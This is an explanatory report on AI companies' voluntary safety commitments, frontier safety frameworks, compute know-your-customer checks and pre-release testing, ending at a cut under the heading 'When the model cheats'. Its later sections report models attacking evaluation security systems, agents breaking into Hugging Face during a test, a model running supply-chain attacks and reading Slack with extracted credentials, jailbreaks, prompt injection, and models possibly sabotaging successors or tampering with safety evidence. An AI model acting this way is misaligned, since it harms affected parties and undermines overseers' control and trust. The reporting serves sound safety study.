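# Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies: risk assessment before release, limits on use, training-data bias, and know-your-customer checks on cloud computing

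## What have AI companies promised?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Since 2022, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to look for dangerous abilities in a model before releasing it, publish what they find, forbid harmful uses and work against bias. Some companies wrote their own promises, and others signed a common text at a government's invitation. During the same period, researchers and at least one large cloud company proposed that anyone who rents out large amounts of computing power should know who the customer is, a measure borrowed from banking.

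### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 used nearly this definition. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Other writers include danger in the definition, as in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), where frontier AI is highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Under the Seoul definition, a model stops being frontier AI when rivals overtake it, even though it can do as much harm as before.

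*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run models. Developers measure a training run in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it took. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites a 55-million-fold growth in training compute since 2010. This growth makes it impractical for most developers to own the hardware they need, so they rent it from *compute providers*, usually cloud companies or data-center operators. One common arrangement is *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers, storage and networks and runs its own software on them. In a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, a supplier verifies who a customer is, who owns it and, in stricter versions, what it will do with the service.

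A developer's main document is its *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The most important part is the set of *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or halt. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether the model can help cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or in weapons development. *Safeguards* are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as training the model to refuse, detecting misuse or restricting access. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-safety research nonprofit METR, found that developers typically plan these evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

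Customers and the public see two other documents. The company reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a *system card*, which some developers call a model card. Its *usage policy* lists what customers may not do with the model. *Training-data bias* is a skew in the data a model learns from that leads the model to treat or portray groups of people unfairly.

### Four texts, 2022 to 2024

| Text | Who signed | What it asks | What follows a breach |
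|---|---|---|---|
| Best practices for deploying language models, June 2022 | Cohere, OpenAI, AI21 Labs | Forbid misuse, reduce unintended harm, work with stakeholders | Nothing; the text is a recommendation |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; from September 2023 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability; from July 2024 Apple | Eight measures, among them outside testing, protection of models against theft, and public reports | No penalty, no named auditor |
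| Partnership on AI guidance, October 2023 | Nobody | Up to 22 practices, depending on the model and its release | Nothing; it binds no company |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu; from February 2025 Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai | Publish a safety framework; withhold a model whose risks stay above its thresholds | No penalty |

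In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), three companies that sell large language models, the kind behind chatbots, recommended that every provider publish usage rules. The rules should prohibit material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement), and high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics. To enforce them, the companies suggested limiting how fast a customer can send requests, filtering content, approving applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.

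These tools reflect how the companies that wrote the advice offered their models, which was through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's own servers. The provider can therefore cut a customer off, which it could not do if anyone could download the model. The companies hoped that their advice would also help those that release models for download.

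To reduce unintended harm, the 2022 recommendations called for thorough evaluation, learning from human feedback, and "minimizing potential sources of bias in training corpora" (the collections of text a model learns from). Under the heading of stakeholders, they called for teams with diverse backgrounds, public disclosure of lessons learned, and decent conditions for the people who review model outputs. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft added statements of support without signing. The later texts address training-data bias less directly. The White House signatories promised research on avoiding harmful bias and reports on a model's effects on fairness, the Partnership on AI asked for support for outside inspection of training data, and the Seoul signatories promised only to prioritize research on societal risks.

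A year later the White House obtained promises. On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The longest concerns red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to bring out harmful behavior. The testers were to examine:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyberattacks
- what a model can do once it controls other systems
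- whether it can copy itself
- bias and discrimination

The companies also promised to share information on risks, guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They agreed to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, report on significant new models, prioritize research on societal risks, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

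The commitments that concern particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples given of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, the commitments don't require a company to red-team or report on a model slightly weaker than its best rival's. The companies also intended the commitments to lapse once regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed two months later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth company to sign, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

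None of the eight commitments covers what happens if a company breaks it. An Associated Press report, carried as Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023), noted on the day of the announcement that some of them call for third-party oversight without specifying who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. An *external auditor*, an outside body that checks whether a company keeps its commitments, would have filled this gap. Egan and Heim judged the pledges unenforceable and unlikely to affect the wider industry. The White House presented them as a first step toward binding obligations.

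In October 2023, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit community of companies, universities, media and civil society groups, issued guidance for developers of *foundation models*, which can be used for many tasks and which others can build applications on. People affiliated with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI helped in the consultation, according to the press release by Partnership on AI (2023), but the organization asked nobody to sign the guidance and described it as "guidelines for voluntary action".

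Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 22 guidelines. The number that apply to a model increases with its capability and how widely it will be available, and all 22 apply to a frontier model under restricted release. Several have no counterpart in the White House text. Under these, developers should publish a "Pre-Systems Card" of planned tests before development begins, so that readers can compare the plan with the later report. They should also set criteria for retiring a model, and measure and disclose environmental impacts. A later edition, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), extends the advice to companies that adapt other developers' models, host them or build applications on them.

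At the AI Seoul Summit, companies agreed to a condition under which they would have to stop. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced sixteen signatories on May 21, 2024, including Zhipu.ai from China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories on February 7, 2025, and MLex (2025) named the four.

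Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without countermeasures. It also promised to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold or is close to crossing one, explain how it will reduce the risk, and set out what it will do if the risk reaches the threshold anyway. In the extreme, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

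The company makes nearly every judgment in that sequence. It sets the threshold, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". It measures the risk and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. There was no penalty for missing the deadline. In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that dates from after the February 2025 additions, seven signatories had yet to publish a framework.

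### Results, processes and disclosures

The four texts contain different kinds of promises, which need very different evidence to check. Some are promises of a result, such as the Seoul signatories' undertaking to "keep risks within defined thresholds". Others are promises to follow a process, whatever the outcome, such as the White House signatories' commitment to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Others are promises of disclosure, such as the White House signatories' agreement to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".

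Anyone can check online whether a company has published a report. Checking whether it followed a process requires access to its records or a witness, such as an outside tester. Checking whether it achieved a result requires a measurement that both sides accept, and the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon is much harder to measure than the number of published reports.

Announcements often present a promise to follow a process as a promise to achieve a result. In the fact sheet for the September 2023 signatories, the White House put the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public" above two commitments, one to test systems and one to share information. A company could test a model thoroughly, find a serious flaw and release the model anyway without breaking either commitment. The Seoul text addresses this gap by requiring a company to act when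 a risk exceeds a threshold, but the company sets that threshold itself.

The same differences appear within a single company's list. Microsoft (2023) published fourteen pledges in July 2023. One was to release an annual transparency report, and the public can check each year whether it has done so. Another was to "support the development of a licensing regime" for highly capable models, which Microsoft could probably break only by openly opposing such a regime.

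### Rewriting a vague pledge

The White House commitments include internal and external red-teaming. To check whether a company has broken this commitment, an outsider has to work out which models it covers, who counts as external, how much time and access the testers needed, and where to find out whether the testing took place.

Microsoft had already answered part of this. For new and highly capable foundation models that it might train itself, it promised tests by one or more independent experts from outside the company, before release, and these would cover dangerous capabilities. It would share summarized results with "key stakeholders" in an appropriate manner. That fixes the timing and a minimum number of testers, but a member of the public still cannot see whether the test happened. A stricter version, with numbers invented for this illustration, might run:

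> Before we offer customers any model under a new name or version number, we will give at least two organizations 20 working days of access to the version we intend to release. We will hold no shares in these organizations. On the day of release we will publish their names, the dates of their access and a summary that each has written and we have not edited. If we release a model without doing this, we will say so on the same page within seven days.

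The trigger is the appearance of a new model name on a price list, which everyone can see. A trigger in FLOP might track the model's power better, but usually only the developer and its compute provider know that figure. Readers can also count the testers and the days. Because the testers write their own summaries, they could contradict the company. If the page is empty on the day of release, that is enough to show that the company has broken its word.

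The rewritten pledge still covers only process and disclosure, so the company could publish two alarming summaries and still release the model. To promise a result, the company would have to add that it will not release a model if either organization finds a particular dangerous ability, and define that ability so that two competent testers would reach the same verdict. The Seoul signatories accepted this standard when they wrote, in a note to their text, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

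One argument for looser wording is that testing methods change quickly, so a company that commits to a particular test may end up running a useless one. The Seoul signatories cited the evolving science as their reason for leaving room to change. That is a better reason for revising a number with notice than for giving no number at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of frameworks from twelve developers, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept them. It also found that a company could score three times the median by adopting the leading practices its peers already use, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness now.

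### Why know-your-customer checks are different

The commitments above bind only the developers that signed them. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks apply to compute providers, so they depend much less on a developer's goodwill. A developer that has signed nothing still needs chips, and if it rents them, the provider already counts chip-hours for billing. Egan and Heim point out that the provider can convert this figure into total operations and can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. However, the checks give the provider less information about the model, because billing records show how much compute a customer used but not whether the resulting model can help with a cyberattack.

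Know-your-customer (KYC) checks were also mostly proposed as a rule rather than promised by companies. Neither the eight White House commitments nor the Seoul text includes them. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing as well as AI, came closest to a pledge when it promised to support the development of an expanded know-your-customer "concept" for AI services, but this did not commit it to checking any customers. Two months later, its president told a Senate subcommittee in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023) that it might be appropriate to require cloud operators to know who is using a highly capable model, at least in sensitive cases.

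According to Smith, leading cloud companies were already voluntarily looking for malicious users, disabling their accounts and assessing new accounts for the risk of fraud. But when Egan and Heim wrote, no US rule required cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before granting access to advanced AI compute. A provider that chose to vet its customers thoroughly would risk losing some to a provider that did not, which may explain why supporters of the idea went to the government. Egan and Heim expected that a legal scheme for overseeing compute would also let the US government verify whether the leading AI companies were carrying out their voluntary commitments.

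## How do companies assess a model's risks before release?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess their models in roughly the same order. They describe how a model could cause serious harm, test whether it reaches their capability thresholds, test its safeguards if it does, decide whether to release it, and publish a system card. However, they set different thresholds and respond differently when a model crosses one.

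### Describing the harm

Companies start with a *threat model*, which describes who or what could cause harm, how, and what prevents it today. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a separate chapter for each threat model. The chapter on automated research describes the threat, then covers the relevant models, their uses, their capabilities and the protections in place, and then gives an overall judgment of the risk.

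A risk threshold should depend on what prevents the harm today. Very few people can design a new biological weapon, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons at a model that can replace those few. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programs. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the resulting weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19. The obstacle to making known weapons is ordinary technical knowledge, so the threshold is lower, and a model reaches it by significantly helping people with, say, an undergraduate science degree.

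Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed either threshold, neither of which is a test score. Its policy used to require testers to devote 1% of compute to bringing out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold buffer below the threshold. Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date.

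Automated AI research has been especially hard to define. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. Under the July revision, it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools sped up research while other factors slowed it down by the same amount, because the overall trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That reasoning is defensible, but it means that models could take over much of the company's research, short of replacing its staff, without reaching the threshold.

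### Drawing out the model's full ability

Some dangerous-capability evaluations run automatically, such as ExploitGym, a public benchmark that university researchers built with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), the model receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack that reads a password stored outside the area the model has permission to use. An AI judge then checks whether the attack used the intended flaw, because models sometimes find another way in.

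Other evaluations need human experts and participants. Anthropic left these out of its biological and chemical tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, because its larger models were already more capable.

A low score means little unless testers have drawn out the model's best performance, a process developers call *elicitation*. A model that refuses dangerous requests looks less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran its threshold tests of Claude Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it adds to its products. For some cyber tests of an earlier model, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version that it had not trained to refuse. Attackers may also put in more work than testers do, so the 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy required testers to match the effort the company expected from real adversaries.

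### Testing the safeguards, with outside help

Once a model reaches a threshold, testers must also check whether its safeguards work. Anthropic requires AI Safety Level 3 (*ASL-3*) protections for a model that can help with known chemical or biological weapons. These include *classifiers*, automated filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges, along with access controls, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and security against theft of the model's weights.

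Red-teamers then look for a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets the model to do what it should refuse. A *universal* jailbreak is more serious because it works across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and it released a version of the model to the public.

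Outside testing varies widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists targeted red-teaming for cyber and biology skills, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners on real uses. Those partners can report everyday failures, but they weren't necessarily trying to break the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the UK institute also tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. METR, the nonprofit that compares safety frameworks, tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could automate AI research. In each case, the company decided what to do with the results.

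### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision after other employees criticize the draft Risk Report. Once the two approve the report, they send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance structure. The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

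The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewer. Otherwise, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were correct.

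At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework gives OpenAI's board a more explicit power to overrule leadership than Anthropic's policy gives its own board.

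Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan. Internal bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council then review and approve the plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company plans. Outside testers have no veto under any of these arrangements.

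The public usually learns the reasons for a release decision after it has been made, because developers tend to publish the system card at launch. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a separate schedule, every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and some that only its employees use. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

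### What the frameworks require

The table compares Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, July 2026) with OpenAI's framework (April 2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Company | Risk domain | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | Keep ASL-3 protections or stronger |
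| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Replaces scarce world-class experts for a well-funded team | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk |
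| Anthropic | Automated research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts make dangerous new ones, or does the whole job unaided | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: adequate safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
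| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | As for biology and chemistry |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | High: as useful to each researcher as a mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates AI research | High: security against theft. Critical: as above |
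| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research | A "critical capability level" for each | A response plan at the alert threshold; a review of the safety argument before public launch |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, so hacking skills like Astra's put a model at OpenAI's top level but don't meet any threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic does test for these skills and acts on the results. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models explains that the company released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is available for general use with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved customers. But outsiders can't check this decision against a written threshold for cyber skills, because the policy doesn't include one.

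The required responses also differ in how firmly they bind the company. OpenAI's framework imposes a duty once a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic's table separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the industry recommendations. For novel weapons, those recommendations would probably mean security near the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND, enough to resist very capable attackers. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold does not promise that level of security.

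Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now commits to delays in two situations, both involving a model past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It may also pause in other circumstances but doesn't promise to.

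In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still used the existing thresholds when it classified Astra two weeks later.

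Meta, xAI and Microsoft also published frameworks in 2025. Meta's February framework started with specific catastrophic outcomes. The company would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of them, and would withhold a model that made one significantly easier but wasn't enough to enable it. xAI's August framework used numerical criteria. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. This is easy to check, but it measures how often the model refuses rather than how much it knows. Microsoft rated models from low to critical risk and let the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release the riskiest ones.

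### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) warned that the company had not yet determined whether Astra had Critical cyber abilities but could not rule them out. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments.

The finding followed on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it satisfies either of two conditions:

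- It can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, at all levels of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but its training data may have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. During the test, it also found two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and used them in an attack.

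Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a web page file, escaped the browser's *sandbox* (the closed-off area meant to contain such attacks) and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results are strong evidence, but they don't quite match the threshold. The published examples concern browser software and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. This was reasonable because a mistaken Critical rating would cause some delay and inconvenience, whereas a mistaken High rating could have left a very capable hacking tool with weaker protections.

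OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards covered both malicious users and the model's own unauthorized actions. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's training failed to stop about one request in twelve, and OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch those.

The company tested for unauthorized actions with *honeypots*, tempting targets that a model should leave alone. It gave each model the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether the model attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to bypass an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

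On this evidence, OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), while limiting access to the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

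### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Later in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 after assessing its risks largely by comparing it with earlier models. In its summary of the tests, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as past the threshold. When discussing Mythos 5.1, one of the comparison models, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model had crossed CB-1.

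The company decided that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and experts who red-teamed it found the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It had trouble producing original ideas. It sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts, and it made scientific mistakes that a user without expertise in the area did not notice. Because of these weaknesses, the model could not replace the rare specialist a team would need.

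This decision depends heavily on expert judgment and on the decision about an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, an outside group, examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in its *Review of the CB risk determination* and noted that the evidence depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the group knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026. If the experts underestimated Mythos 5.1, comparing Opus 5.5 with it could repeat the mistake.

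The decision about whether Opus 5.5 passed CB-2 matters less than the two labels suggest, because Anthropic already gave the model broader biology safeguards than CB-1 requires. These safeguards restrict some research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic applied narrower safeguards to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it judged much less capable in this area. For a model past CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3 protections to a wider set of uses, so Opus 5.5 already has much of what the plan calls for.

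To assess whether Opus 5.5 could automate research, Anthropic gave it an internal test made from engineering problems that the company's staff had solved. The model scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. The company had also seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress because of AI. METR's outside tests were consistent with this assessment, according to Anthropic.

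### Why assessment is moving earlier

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this during ExploitGym, an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, so an assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

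After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to isolate its training systems better and strengthen its monitoring. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, but OpenAI applied the lessons to it because a model with its skills could cause the same kind of damage during development. Some larger runs of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted a large one on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards "across all stages of the training process".

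Internal use also creates a slower danger, because developers now rely on their models to write code and do research. Anthropic worries that such a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about how safe those successors are. Its Risk Reports must therefore cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models its published analyses already cover, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, even if it never releases the model.

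A company that assesses a model during training needs a way to decide whether training can continue. One proposal is a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. On that view, a company could need to make a safety case before it continues a training run.

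In a safety case, the developer has to start with a claim and support it, whereas a system card can list a hundred test results without explaining why, together, they make a model safe. For Astra, the claim might be that no unapproved user can get it to attack a hardened system. OpenAI would then need to argue that the model refuses most such requests, that the classifiers catch nearly all of the rest, and that a jailbreak that defeats one layer is unlikely to defeat the other. The 91.5% refusal rate supports only the first point. A critic could accept that figure and still reject the conclusion, for instance by finding a jailbreak that gets past both layers.

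The same method would apply to the run that OpenAI restarted in August. The company would have to write down which accidents could happen during training, why the new controls would prevent or contain them, and what result would lead it to stop the run again. Reviewers could examine that reasoning before the run continued, while the plan was still easy to change.

Google DeepMind reviews safety cases before it releases models that have reached certain thresholds, and in September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It now recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that they have contained the risk, where it previously recommended a list of controls for each future level of ability. This leaves room for better methods but makes companies harder to compare,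 and Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It believes third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough.

The arguments may also become harder to trust as models improve. Anthropic expects that systems able to automate AI research could produce much of the evidence in their own risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate it. The company recommends that developers of such systems meet very high standards of evidence and check whether a model has tampered with the results.

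## How much can a pre-release assessment show?

A pre-release assessment can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, because one success in a fair test is enough. Showing that a model is safe is much harder. A pass shows only that the tested version, with the tools and safeguards it had, rarely or never produced a dangerous result on the chosen tasks, given the effort testers put in. How far that justifies a release depends on the number of runs and on how closely the tests resemble what customers and attackers will do.

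### What a clean record means

Suppose testers run a model 100 times and never see the failure they are looking for. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^100, which is below 5% for any *p* above about 3%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3%. The real rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test doesn't rule out 3%, and at that rate a million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

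A handy approximation for the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

Automated tests can be run tens of thousands of times, enough for rare failures to appear. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and recorded 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages. Astra's rate was about 630 flags per million tasks, with a range of roughly 430 to 880 from sampling error alone. A flag doesn't prove harm,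 but even this improved rate would produce many incidents in a product that handles millions of tasks.

Malicious users make failures more likely because they choose the input and can try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to divert the model from its user's request. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in a separate jailbreak test, which the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Classifiers and account monitoring might stop an attacker long before the thousandth attempt.

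### Why a result may not carry over to real use

These calculations assume that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, which they seldom are. OpenAI builds many of its tests from difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates probably overstate how often Astra fails with ordinary customers. But real use is harder in other respects, because customers connect a model to their own files and accounts, let it work for hours and ask for things that no tester thought of.

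The same model can also look safe in one test and unsafe in another. Astra had a perfect record in OpenAI's honeypot tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then put both models in a simulated internet where they could attempt a *supply-chain attack*, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

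The set-up partly explains this. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how the finished product behaves. It does mean that the zero result in OpenAI's honeypots applied to one kind of temptation, not to unauthorized behavior in general. OpenAI had already added this warning to its system card on September 9, six days after the release: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

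### When the model cheats

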